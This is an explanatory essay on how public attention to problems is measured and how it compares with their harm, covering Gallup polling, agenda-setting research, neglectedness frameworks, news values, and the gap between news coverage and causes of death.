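# Does public attention track the importance of problems, and can AI shift it?

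## What attention and importance mean and how they are measured

Public attention is the time, news space and thought that people and institutions give to problems. All of these are limited, so problems compete for them. A famine, a jump in rents and a faulty aircraft part may all need action in the same week, but a newspaper has one front page and most readers have half an hour at best. Political scientists, psychologists and communication researchers have studied this competition for decades, and more recently they have also studied the software that ranks what people see. Much of their research is about whether the problems with the most at stake also get the most attention. To find out, they have to measure attention and stakes separately, and both are hard to measure.

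### Why attention is scarce

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why attention is scarce in a 1971 essay on organisations in an "information-rich world", which Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) excerpts at length. Simon argued that information uses up its receivers' attention much as rabbits use up lettuce, so the more information there is, the less attention is left for each piece. Most of the cost of information also falls on the receiver. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* really cost them, including the hours they spent reading it.

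So supplying more information does not stop problems from being neglected. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and the staff could read any faster.

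Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, thought Simon's account was too simple. He described attention as a series of steps: noticing something, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. Attention to a problem can stop at any of these steps. A country may notice a danger in thousands of headlines and never respond, which is one reason different measures of attention disagree.

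### Three agendas

Researchers distinguish three rankings of problems. The media agenda ranks them by news coverage, the public agenda by citizens' stated priorities, and the policy agenda by what governments act on. Most communication researchers use "agenda-setting" to mean the effect of news coverage on which problems people consider important, not on what people want done about them.

Media, public and policy attention can differ, so a measure of one may not be a good measure of another. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, admit that scholars in their own field, policy studies, once commonly assumed that media attention and public attention matched. Media scholars studied how coverage affects the public but rarely checked whether policy changed too.

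### Asking people

The oldest measure of the public agenda is the "most important problem" question, which the polling company Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In July 2026, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% inflation (Gallup, 2026). The percentages for all categories add up to 133% because people may name more than one problem.

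The open question about the most important problem measures salience, meaning how readily a problem comes to mind as a priority. Concern is how worried people say they are when an interviewer names the problem, and the two can differ widely. In March 2026, 61% of Americans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about healthcare, the highest figure among the 16 domestic issues in *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026), but only 3% named it as the most important problem that month. Roughly a third of adults were highly worried about illegal immigration, which put it near the bottom of the list, yet 14% named immigration in the open question.

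The main reason is that the scale lets respondents worry a great deal about all 16 issues, and more than half of Americans worried at least "a fair amount" about each one. The open question makes people choose, as an editor must when filling a front page, so it is closer to attention in Simon's sense. Another weakness of the scale is that answers shift with party politics. Across the issues, the average share of Republicans reporting high worry fell from 53% in Joe Biden's last year as president to 30% in Donald Trump's second year back in office, while the share of Democrats rose from 37% to 51%. Changes in the problems themselves are unlikely to explain such large shifts in opposite directions.

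Closed lists, from which respondents pick one top issue, again force them to choose between problems, but the pollster decides which problems are listed. A problem missing from the list scores zero. Gallup's 16 worries are all domestic, so they left out the war with Iran, which was intensifying at the time, while 5% of respondents to the open question that month named war in the Middle East.

Open answers have the opposite difficulty, because someone has to sort them afterwards, and the choice of categories can change which problem ranks first. In June 2026 the government was Gallup's largest single category, at 26%, but 36% of respondents named some economic problem, and Gallup had divided those answers among inflation, jobs, fuel prices and other categories. A broad category can also hide opposite complaints. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*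 reported that when Gallup asked a similar question in 107 countries in 2025, the United States was one of only nine to put politics first. Democrats mostly meant Trump, while Republicans were more likely to mean Democrats or corruption.

The words "this country" and "today" in the question also steer people away from global or future problems. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned about 900 Americans to one of four versions of the question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

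| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, country, today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem, world, today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem, world, future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious problem, world, future, if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later compared the first and last versions and found nearly the same jump for the environment, from 2% to 21%. Someone who saw only the answers to the standard question would have concluded that Americans hardly thought about the environment.

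It is also unclear whose priorities people report. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, separates a personal reading of the question (what matters most to me) from a contextual one (what tops the national agenda). In data from the 2005 British election, people often named the issues prominent in the campaign without being particularly knowledgeable about them. iMediaEthics' *Polling American Minds* calls the question a "Pollster Test" that respondents pass by repeating what they have heard in the news.

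### An important issue or a bad year?

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien raised the most serious objection to the question in a 2005 article. In the working-paper version, Wlezien (2003), *On the Salience of Political Issues*, he points out that the question asks for the most important *problem*, and an issue can matter a great deal without being a problem at the moment. He multiplies how much an issue matters to a person by how badly it is going, and treats the issue with the highest product as the one the person names.

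Suppose a voter rates the importance of defence at 6 and of the economy at 5. In a tense year, defence is going badly, with a severity of 8, and the economy tolerably, with a severity of 4. Multiplying importance by severity gives 48 for defence and 20 for the economy, so the voter names defence as the most important problem. A treaty then lowers the severity of the defence problem to 3 and its product to 18. The voter now names the economy, although the economy is no worse and the voter cares about defence as much as before.

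Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000 using just two indicators of trouble: an index of leading economic indicators, and the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. Together they accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic answers, just under 60% for foreign affairs and about 68% for everything else. Changes in importance can explain at most the remainder, which also contains survey error. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because there are fewer than thirty yearly observations and the Russia series stops in 1994, after which Wlezien carried the last value forward. A more convincing finding is that when the economy worsened, economic answers rose and other answers fell by almost the same amount. This loss of attention to one problem because another gains it is called crowding out.

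Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people give "strikingly similar" answers when asked about the most important "issue" and the most important "problem". They concluded that a good measure of issue importance "remains elusive". Either wording is therefore a reasonable gauge of salience but a poor guide to how much is at stake.

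### Counting stories, hearings and searches

Researchers mostly measure the media agenda by counting news stories. Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, held more than 1.8 billion stories by December 2025, according to *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026). A search returns both the number of matching stories and their percentage of everything the chosen outlets published. The percentage is usually more reliable because the total number of stories Media Cloud collects has declined since 2022, which would make many problems seem to be losing coverage on raw counts. Its team has not established why, though tighter blocking of automated collection is one possible cause. The percentage still depends on which stories are in the archive. Paywalls keep some out, and 44% of those included are in English. A keyword count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a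 long investigation, and it doesn't measure whether anyone read either.

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, uses software that scans world news every 15 minutes and records events as who did what to whom. For *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025), three reviewers compared 1,200 of its records with the original articles and found the key fields right only about 55% of the time. Up to 20% of records were duplicates. Duplicates are a serious problem for counting floods but less so for measuring attention, since ten reports of one flood are ten pieces of coverage. The geographical skew matters more for measuring attention. Ten countries supplied 51.7% of the events, and Britain's statistics office, the ONS, also judged Western and especially American media to be over-represented. A low GDELT count for a problem in Chad may therefore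 reflect the choice of sources more than the world's interest.

The Comparative Agendas Project covers governments as well as the news. Its researchers assign each item, such as a congressional hearing, law or newspaper story, to one of the 21 major topics and 220 subtopics in the *CAP Codebook*. Its American data also include Gallup's most important problem answers, so the government, news and public agendas can be compared under similar headings. Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman (2019), in *The Comparative Agendas Project*, explain that the project records topics but not political positions or framing, because nobody could code those consistently across every subject. A hearing to promote nuclear power and a hearing to attack it therefore count the same. Because each item gets only one topic, a hearing on pesticides in drinking water has to go under a single heading, and problems that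 span several headings look smaller than they are.

Searches and page views measure active curiosity day by day, without a pollster's prompting. But people search for what they don't know, so they may think a great deal about a familiar problem and rarely search for it, while a celebrity's illness produces a spike in searches. Google Trends also reports searches on a relative scale, with the highest point in each comparison set to 100, so a peak of 100 may represent a million searches or a few thousand.

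### Importance as expected harm

Opinion is a poor guide to importance, so the usual measure is expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome of a problem by its severity and adding up the results. The difficulty is choosing the unit of severity.

Deaths are the simplest unit and often the best recorded. But counting deaths treats a death at 90 the same as a death at 9, and it largely misses depression, blindness and chronic pain. Health economists therefore count years of healthy life lost. They add the years lost to early death to the years people live with illness or disability, after multiplying the years of illness or disability by a severity weight between 0 and 1. People dispute those weights, and the unit still leaves out poverty, lost freedom and damage to nature.

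Either unit, applied to last year's records, gives zero for a disaster that has not happened yet. Probability-weighted loss includes such disasters by multiplying the harm a problem could do by the probability of that harm. For unprecedented events, however, informed people's estimates of that probability may differ a hundredfold.

Here are four invented problems. A disease of old age kills 50,000 people a year, who lose 8 healthy years each. Road crashes kill 10,000 younger people a year, who lose 50 years each. A pain disorder kills nobody but affects two million people at a severity weight of 0.3. A severe pandemic has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year and would kill 100 million people, who would lose 40 healthy years each.

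| Invented problem | Deaths, ordinary year | Healthy years lost, ordinary year | Expected healthy years lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease of old age | 50,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Road crashes | 10,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Pain disorder | 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Severe pandemic | 0 | 0 | 4,000,000 |

The disease comes first in the first column and last in the final one.

### The attention ratio

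The attention ratio is a problem's share of attention divided by its share of harm. A ratio of 1 means attention is proportional to harm, 2 means the problem gets twice its proportional share, and 0.5 means it gets half. The ratio doesn't establish whether attention should be proportional to harm.

Suppose newspapers print 1,000 stories about these four problems: 300 on the disease, 600 on road crashes and 50 on each of the others. The disease gets 30% of the coverage and causes 83% of the harm, measured in deaths. Its ratio of coverage to harm is 0.30 / 0.83, or about 0.36.

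| Invented problem | Ratio by deaths | Ratio by healthy years, ordinary year | Ratio by expected healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease of old age | 0.36 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Road crashes | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Pain disorder | undefined | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Severe pandemic | undefined | undefined | 0.07 |

With the same 1,000 stories, the disease is neglected, covered roughly in proportion or heavily over-covered, depending on the column. Comparisons of news coverage with causes of death use the first column, where the pandemic has no ratio because its share of harm is zero.

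The ratio is just as sensitive to how its numerator is measured. Healthcare's 3% on the open question in March 2026 was about 2% of all answers given. Its 61% on the worry scale was about 9% of all "great deal" responses across the 16 issues. Using 9% instead of 2% as the numerator would make healthcare's ratio about four times as high.

For rare disasters, though, the probability usually matters most. If the chance of the invented pandemic is 1 in 100,000 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected loss drops to 40,000 healthy years and its ratio rises from 0.07 to 1.9. The same 50 stories are then nearly twice the pandemic's proportional share of coverage.

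## How much attention a problem ought to get

At an attention ratio of 1, a problem that causes a tenth of the harm gets a tenth of the attention. Whether that is the best allocation depends on how quickly the returns to attention fall. Attention is valuable only for what it leads to, such as a repaired dam or a better vaccine, and the first hour spent on a problem may lead to much more than the thousandth.

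### When proportional attention is best

Let *a* be the share of attention a problem gets, and *w* a weight for how much good attention to that problem does. Suppose the good done is w log a. Every doubling of attention to a problem then does the same amount of good, so going from one hour to two helps as much as going from 100 hours to 200. A little extra attention does good at a rate of w/a, the slope of the curve. If w/a is higher for one problem than for another, moving a little attention from the second to the first does more good overall. The total good is therefore greatest when w/a is the same for every problem, so the shares should be proportional to the weights. If there are only two problems, with weights of 8 and 2, they should get 80% and 20% of the attention.

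Now suppose the good done is w times the square root of a. Returns still diminish, but more slowly. The slope is w/(2√a), which is equal across problems when √a is proportional to w, so the best shares are proportional to w squared. The weights of 8 and 2 turn into 64 and 4, and the split is about 94/6. The slower the returns fall off, the more the heavier problem should get:

| Good done by attention | Problem with weight 8 | Problem with weight 2 |
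|---|---|---|
| −w/a (returns fall off very fast) | 67% | 33% |
| w log a | 80% | 20% |
| w√a | 94% | 6% |
| w × a (returns never fall off) | 100% | 0% |

It is far from clear which curve describes public attention, but a wrong guess between the middle two loses fairly little. If the square root is right and people split their attention 80/20, they lose as much as if they had wasted about 5% of it. If the logarithm is right and they split it 94/6, the loss is about 11%. The proportional 80/20 split is therefore the safer guess.

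The logarithm also has theoretical support. Cotton-Barratt's essay *Areas of endeavour*, from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, considers fields with many separate problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a field has ten questions that each take a day to answer, ten that each take 10 days and ten that each take 100, and the hard questions are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest need 10 days for the first ten answers, 100 more for the next ten and 1,000 more for the last ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total work brings the same additional benefit, so the benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the work.

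Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest. The argument is about research effort, and newspaper coverage may not follow the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt also conjectures that someone who knows how valuable each problem is to solve, but not how hard, should work on all of them at once, dividing effort in proportion to their benefits. That situation is closer to an editor's.

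### Solvability and the work already being done

The weight w depends on how much can be done about a problem as well as how much harm it does. A problem that nobody can do anything about has a weight near zero, however many people it hurts. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, therefore separates three quantities. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of it that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. Multiplying the three gives the good done by one more person or dollar. In the derivation's terms, scale times solvability is w, and neglectedness is 1/a.

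Neglectedness can vary by a factor of more than a thousand. By the framework's figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

For one person choosing a career, this is close to advice to avoid popular problems. But if everyone followed it, people would keep moving to whichever problem had the highest w/a until the values were equal, which happens at the proportional split. 80,000 Hours similarly says that an individual can look for the single most pressing problem, while a large group should usually spread out over several.

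*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that solvability varies by two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people bother to analyse. If doubling the effort solves 10% of a typical problem, one that is ten times less solvable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to get the same 10%. Few solvable problems are that hard. Differences in solvability could still easily explain an attention ratio of 0.5, but probably not one of 0.0001.

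Existing work matters just as much. If the weights are again 8 and 2 and returns are logarithmic, the best split of 100 hours is still 80 on the heavier problem and 20 on the lighter one. If specialists already spend 60 of those hours on the heavier problem and none on the lighter one, the public should divide the remaining 40 equally. Anyone who measured only the public's attention would wrongly conclude that the heavier problem was badly neglected.

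The calculation treats an hour of public attention and an hour of specialist work as interchangeable, but they often aren't. A dam inspector can find faults that voters can't, but it may take pressure from voters to make a parliament pay for repairs. When a lack of money or permission is holding specialists up, public attention may be worth more on a problem that already has many of them than on one that has few or none.

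Critics of the framework mostly object to its use of neglectedness. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that it is a weak guide when other people are well informed, fairly rational and share one's values, because they may have had good reasons to stay away. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect counts only if the reasons for it are bad. It gives the example of ageing, which is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study the causes of ageing, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

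*Against neglectedness* adds that the total attention a problem gets can mislead, because opposing efforts cancel out. Some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others fight it, yet both groups make climate change look well attended to. Press coverage can mislead in the same way, since half the stories may undo the effect of the other half.

The precision of the scores is also in doubt. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which authors turn their existing opinions into numbers and then treat the numbers as evidence. 80,000 Hours's own scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

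The most damaging objection to proportional attention is that the returns to attention may not diminish at first. A half-developed vaccine, for example, protects nobody. *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems", because nearly all the benefit arrives when the last piece is in place. Donny Feng argues that returns in real life mostly follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and gives solar energy as an example. Suppose two equally important reforms each need 60 hours of public attention before a legislature will act, and the public has 100 hours. A proportional split would give each reform 50 hours, and neither would pass. It would be better to pass one reform now and turn to the other next year.

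### Citizens who wait for an alarm

Some scholars of news defend concentrated bursts of attention on different grounds. They reject the ideal of the "informed citizen" who follows every major issue, which American reformers promoted around 1900. Schudson (1998), in *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, thinks this ideal asks people to be "political backpackers" who do everything for themselves. He notes that most people are happy to camp for a few days, but at home they use a stove and rely on others for things like pasteurising milk.

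Schudson's alternative is the "monitorial" citizen, who scans the news instead of studying it. Such a citizen is like a parent watching children at a swimming pool, who looks idle and isn't gathering information but will move at once if a child is in trouble. On this view, citizens need headlines first of all, and being short did not make Paul Revere's warning that the redcoats were coming any less useful.

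In *A New Standard of News Quality*, the political scientist John Zaller (2003) turns this idea into a standard for journalists. He borrows from work on how the US Congress oversees government agencies. Congress could send out "police patrols" to inspect everything, but it mostly relies on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from people hurt by a policy. Zaller wants popular news to work like a burglar alarm, with loud, dramatic coverage that is impossible to miss and comes at irregular intervals and "not too often". He still wants reporters to look for small problems before they grow. Parties and interest groups do much of the watching, because they have the motive and the expertise.

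Zaller's reasons are partly practical. Most people won't read comprehensive coverage, and those who will are the least likely to change their votes. Vote swings between elections come disproportionately from the least informed voters, so more demanding news would not reach the people who decide the result.

Zaller's reanalysis of Douglas Arnold's study of local newspapers shows how far this standard can depart from proportionality. Of 22 members of Congress seeking re-election, five lost or came close to losing. Their races got an average of 81 articles each, compared with about 18 for the other 17. If every seat matters equally, the close races had an attention ratio of about 2.5 and the safe ones about 0.6. Zaller thinks coverage should work this way, since there was no point in rousing voters where no strong challenger had found anything to attack. He faults the one newspaper, the *Chicago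 Sun-Times*, that gave a close race only 16 articles.

### False alarms and silent ones

Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, replies that the news already works this way, with bad results. Alarms ring constantly, often over trivia, and drive audiences away. In the early 1990s, American television ran more and more stories about savage crime while the murder rate was falling and other serious crime was flat. Politicians took up the issue, and the "three-strikes" laws that followed sent many people to prison, often for relatively minor offences.

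The opposite error occurs when a real problem sets off no alarm. Journalists tend to cover a problem when officials fight about it in public, so one that suits both sides can get little coverage for years. Bennett gives the example of safe seats. Zaller takes the lack of a contest as a sign that voters can relax, but incumbents and many interest groups benefit from uncompetitive elections and have no reason to complain about them.

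Bennett has no systematic count of false alarms, and one crime wave can't establish how common they are. But simple arithmetic suggests that they will be hard to avoid, even for a very good press. If there were 10 serious problems and 1,000 harmless ones, and the press raised the alarm for 9 of the serious ones and only 5% of the harmless ones, it would still raise 50 false alarms. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

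Journalists can improve those odds only by checking, and checking requires some of the routine patrolling that Zaller wants popular news to give up. Bennett and Zaller both admire the coverage of Vice-President Dan Quayle's 1992 attack on Murphy Brown, a television character who had a child outside marriage. Quayle had linked that year's Los Angeles riots to the breakdown of two-parent families. Headline writers mocked the remark, but by the third day television reporters were examining the government's family policies. Zaller credits the drama, while Bennett credits the habits of serious reporting that kept the policy issues in view.

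Bennett's last question is the hardest for the alarm standard. Zaller wants alarms for important issues, but Bennett asks, important "by what measure, or by whose determination?" Nobody can call an alarm false without some estimate of what is at stake. An alarm is also useful only if there is still time to act, which for parents at a pool is perhaps a minute.

### Leaving problems to specialists

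A problem can also be important yet need hardly any public attention. Siegel (2021), in *Salience principles for democracy*, gives the example of fire departments, which matter a great deal even though not everyone has to think about them. Schudson likewise points out that Americans handed firefighting to professionals long ago, and need only keep a smoke detector and know whom to call.

Delegation works when specialists know what to do, have the money and authority to do it, and cannot hide a failure for long. Purifying city water and finding dangerous asteroids both fit these conditions well. Such problems need little *public* attention, even though the harm at stake is large.

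Somebody still has to watch the specialists. In later work that Siegel discusses, Schudson argued that an attentive "inner circle" is enough, because leaders will fear exposure even if most people never follow the news. Siegel objects that leaders will fear exposure only if the wider public might hear of it and care. When Mark Meadows, Donald Trump's chief of staff, defended officials who had repeatedly broken the law on political campaigning by government employees, he said that nobody "outside the Beltway" cared. If he was right, those officials had little reason to fear being exposed by the inner circle.

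Delegation fails outright when the people in charge are causing the harm. Siegel describes how the *Kansas City Star* reported dozens of changes to a school district's boundaries over two years, some of them only a block long. The reports were accurate, but as the paper's own journalists acknowledged in 2020, they did not explain that the district was evading desegregation law, so they gave no warning to families who relied on the district to run its schools lawfully.

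Other problems need public attention because experts can't solve them alone. A carbon tax or a vaccination campaign depends on millions of people accepting a cost or changing what they do. Sometimes public pressure is needed to overcome a powerful interest. *Neglectedness is overrated* gives the example of slavery, which Britain and the United States abolished when it was highly profitable, after Quakers, evangelical Christians and others had built a mass movement against it. More attention made that problem easier to solve. But the first few campaigners may have achieved more per person than the thousands who joined later.

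### Three tests

Proportionality is the first test of whether a problem gets the attention it ought to. If the attention ratio, measured by expected harm, is far from 1, the problem's solvability or the work already being done on it may still explain the gap. Adjustments for these factors are rough, so only large gaps are good evidence of neglect.

The second test, alarm accuracy, measures both the share of serious problems that set off a burst of attention in time to act and the share of bursts that concern serious problems. Both figures are needed because a press that constantly raises alarms can score perfectly on the first and terribly on the second.

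The third test is whether the people who can reduce the harm give it enough attention. This test comes closest to what matters, but it is the hardest to apply, because someone has to work out who those people are and how much attention is enough. For drinking water in a well-run city, they are a few engineers and inspectors and whoever checks their work, while for a carbon tax they include most of the electorate.

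## How news organisations choose which problems to cover

Newspaper editors pick stories one at a time from what has reached the newsroom that day, and the media agenda is the sum of those choices. Nobody ranks the world's problems and divides the pages accordingly, so a problem can go uncovered without any editor deciding that it is unimportant.

### From an event to a story

Newsrooms find events by watching the places that reliably produce them. They assign reporters to beats, such as the courts or the police, and buy reports ("wire copy") from news agencies with staff in places where the newsroom has none. This works best for problems that some institution already records. The police hear about most shootings quickly, and courts schedule their hearings in advance. It works less well for gradual harms that nobody announces, such as the narrowing of a smoker's arteries. Ben-Menachem (2026),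 in *Clickbait Crime News?*, notes that editors have long valued crime stories because they are cheap and in steady supply, as well as widely read.

Other events reach editors as press releases. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) matched 128,131 releases with the output of 17 outlets, which picked up 42% of them. The rate ranged from 4.8% for releases about beauty to 59.2% for those about government. Knowing who sent a release improved predictions of whether it would be picked up more than knowing its topic did. These figures only partly reflect editors' judgement, because much of the output at some financial outlets was automated or came from outside contributors. Still, a problem is probably less likely to be covered if its victims have no press office.

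Editors choose stories by news values, the qualities that make an event seem worth reporting. They look for novelty (something has changed since yesterday), drama, nearness to the audience, and identifiable people. None of these depends on how many people a problem harms. A child going missing in the next town has all four qualities, while a rise in kidney failure has hardly any. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) defends the result on the grounds that in most places, at most times, nothing unusual is happening. A record of unusual events is therefore bound to give a distorted picture of the world.

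Editors can see how many people are reading each story online. Ben-Menachem interviewed 58 crime journalists in 40 American newsrooms between 2022 and 2024. One editor remembered a screen called the "Hunger Games board", on which each reporter's box grew or shrank with their share of the site's traffic. Another editor's newsroom had reassigned its court reporter because day-to-day updates on cases often drew only 200 views. Crime desks mostly had little reason to worry about traffic. One editor, whose public safety team consistently had the highest figures, felt luckier than the education team because few people read about school board meetings.

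Audience figures don't always lead editors to run more crime news, though. Between 2015 and 2020 many American newspapers began to care less about page views and more about subscriptions. Editors found that routine crime briefs, which local television produces faster, persuaded few people to pay. Several newsrooms used the figures to justify cutting coverage of robberies, car crashes and nonfatal shootings, and some put the effort into longer pieces about victims or official misconduct.

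### Following the competition

When one outlet publishes a story, its rivals soon publish it too. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, tracked French news events across websites and found that a quarter of stories reappeared elsewhere in under four minutes. In the working-paper version, Cagé and colleagues estimated that only 33% of online content was original. Copying costs far less than reporting, but outlets that did original reporting tended to attract more readers.

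When news organisations follow each other, one event can get weeks of coverage. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) describes how these "media storms" develop. After a big event, editors lower the bar for related stories, so a minor chemical leak makes the news if it comes a week after a major one. They also cover a story more when they see other outlets leading with it. *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques* (2018) cites an estimate that stories of this size take up just over 11% of all coverage and last about 15 days on average.

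It is harder to establish why outlets resemble each other. They may print the same agency copy, imitate a prestigious paper, or herd, following other outlets because nobody is sure yet how big a story is. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) points out that two outlets' coverage would be correlated in all three cases, so the correlation can't show which explanation is right. Better tests would look at the angle and timing of stories. If outlets imitate a prestigious paper, they should adopt its angle even on stories where they share no agency copy. If they are herding, they should follow each other's timing most closely on new and uncertain stories.

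### Why a steady harm makes few stories

Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day. If the daily total varied only by chance, it would typically differ from the average by about 45 deaths, or 2%, so a reporter who covered it on Monday would have almost nothing to add on Tuesday.

The number of news stories about a harm depends on how many separate events it produces and how many developments follow each one. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, in seven incidents. Each incident had suspects, whose arrest, trial and sentencing could lead to further stories. A death from heart disease is usually one event with no developments, and it seldom gets more than an obituary.

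Constant harms get into the news when there is an event to report, such as a lawsuit, a new drug or a fight over the price of insulin. Slow improvements are hard to report for the same reason as slow harms. American death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen greatly since the 1990s, but the decline was gradual, so there was no particular day on which to report it.

### What Americans die from and what they read about

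Causes of death are a good test of how these habits affect coverage, because governments record them well. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu, compares the number of people in the United States who died from each cause in 2023 with the number of articles about it in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It includes the 12 leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which the media cover heavily. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage.

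Both percentages are calculated only among the 15 causes. These causes account for 76% of American deaths, so heart disease and cancer make up about 43% of *all* deaths. The 7% is a share of the articles about these causes, not of everything the outlets published, so it would stay the same if an outlet doubled its coverage of every cause.

For the *New York Times*, the attention ratios by deaths look like this:

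| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | just under 1% | over 40% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | 18% | about 26,000 |

Our World in Data puts terrorism's share of news coverage at just over 18,000 times its share of deaths. That ratio appears to come from rounding terrorism's share of deaths up to 0.001%. Using the unrounded share, 16 deaths out of 2.3 million, and the 18% of coverage reported in Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) gives a ratio of about 26,000. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because one more attack with 16 victims would have halved it. Owen (2019) describes an earlier comparison by a student, Owen Shen, based on the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. It put terrorism's share of coverage at 3,900 times its share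 of deaths, and homicide's at 31 times. The homicide ratio is based on thousands of deaths and differs far less between the two comparisons.

The three outlets' coverage was similar. Fox News gave somewhat more space to homicide and the *New York Times* to terrorism, but these differences were much smaller than the gap between each outlet's coverage and the mortality figures. The similarity could come from outlets copying each other or from editors independently applying the same news values.

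*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), a methods document, explains how articles were counted. An article counted towards a cause of death if it contained one of that cause's keywords and had related words within 1,000 words of each other, which removed most passing mentions. Articles about prevention or underlying causes counted too, so a story about insulin prices went under diabetes.

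The searches for violent causes were broad. The terrorism search included "hostage" and "extremism" and picked up articles about conflicts abroad, although all 16 deaths were in the United States. This must have made a large difference in 2023, the year of Hamas's attack on Israel. The homicide search included "assault", "killing" and "shooting", so it picked up attacks that killed nobody. It would apparently also count a basketball report that mentioned a team's shooting twice. Acisu had golf removed from the stroke search and thinks the remaining false positives are about equally common for every cause. That seems unlikely, given how common words like "shooting" are.

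The broad result held up in Acisu's checks, however. Counting articles with a single mention often at least doubled the totals, but much of the increase for diseases came from obituaries, and the overall picture changed little. A collection of more than 200 American outlets gave more coverage to cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less to terrorism, with otherwise similar shares. Coverage didn't match *global* deaths either, since malaria and tuberculosis, which kill mostly outside the United States, got almost none. A correction after publication removed overdoses from the count of accidents, where they had been counted a second time. This lowered accidents' share of deaths from 9.5% to 7.8% and changed little else.

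Isch's *Death in the news* describes a 2025 study that matched monthly deaths from 14 risks with newspaper coverage from 1999 to 2020. This can show whether coverage of a disease rises when the disease gets worse, which one year of data can't. Changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths from it, but coverage of cancer had no visible connection with cancer deaths. Newspapers published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism.

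The 2% figure makes coverage look slightly worse than it is, because monthly deaths from a chronic disease vary mostly with the seasons and chance, which reporters would have no reason to write about. But the study covers 22 years, long enough for several of these risks to grow or shrink a great deal, and coverage barely responded.

### Do readers drive the gap?

Ritchie, Acisu and Mathieu partly blame readers. They argue that people are more likely to click on a story about murder than one about kidney disease, so outlets that need traffic publish more murder stories.

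The largest experimental evidence on what readers click comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines, from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The 2.3% is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

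Later work has supported the finding that negativity attracts clicks. Matias (2024) reported that a caching fault had probably spoiled the randomisation in 22% of the Upworthy archive's tests. Robertson and colleagues dropped the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used language models to judge what each headline meant instead of counting words from a list. They also found that negativity attracted clicks, but did not replicate the finding that positivity reduced them. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* found a larger effect, 9.9%, for negative headlines that also used language about group identities.

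But these trials test something narrower than the claim about murders and kidneys. They only compare headlines for the *same* story, so the results can help editors decide how to word a story but not which problem to cover. The results for emotional words also only partly fit the claim. Sad words raised clicks, angry words had no clear effect, and fearful words lowered them, which Robertson and colleagues had not expected.

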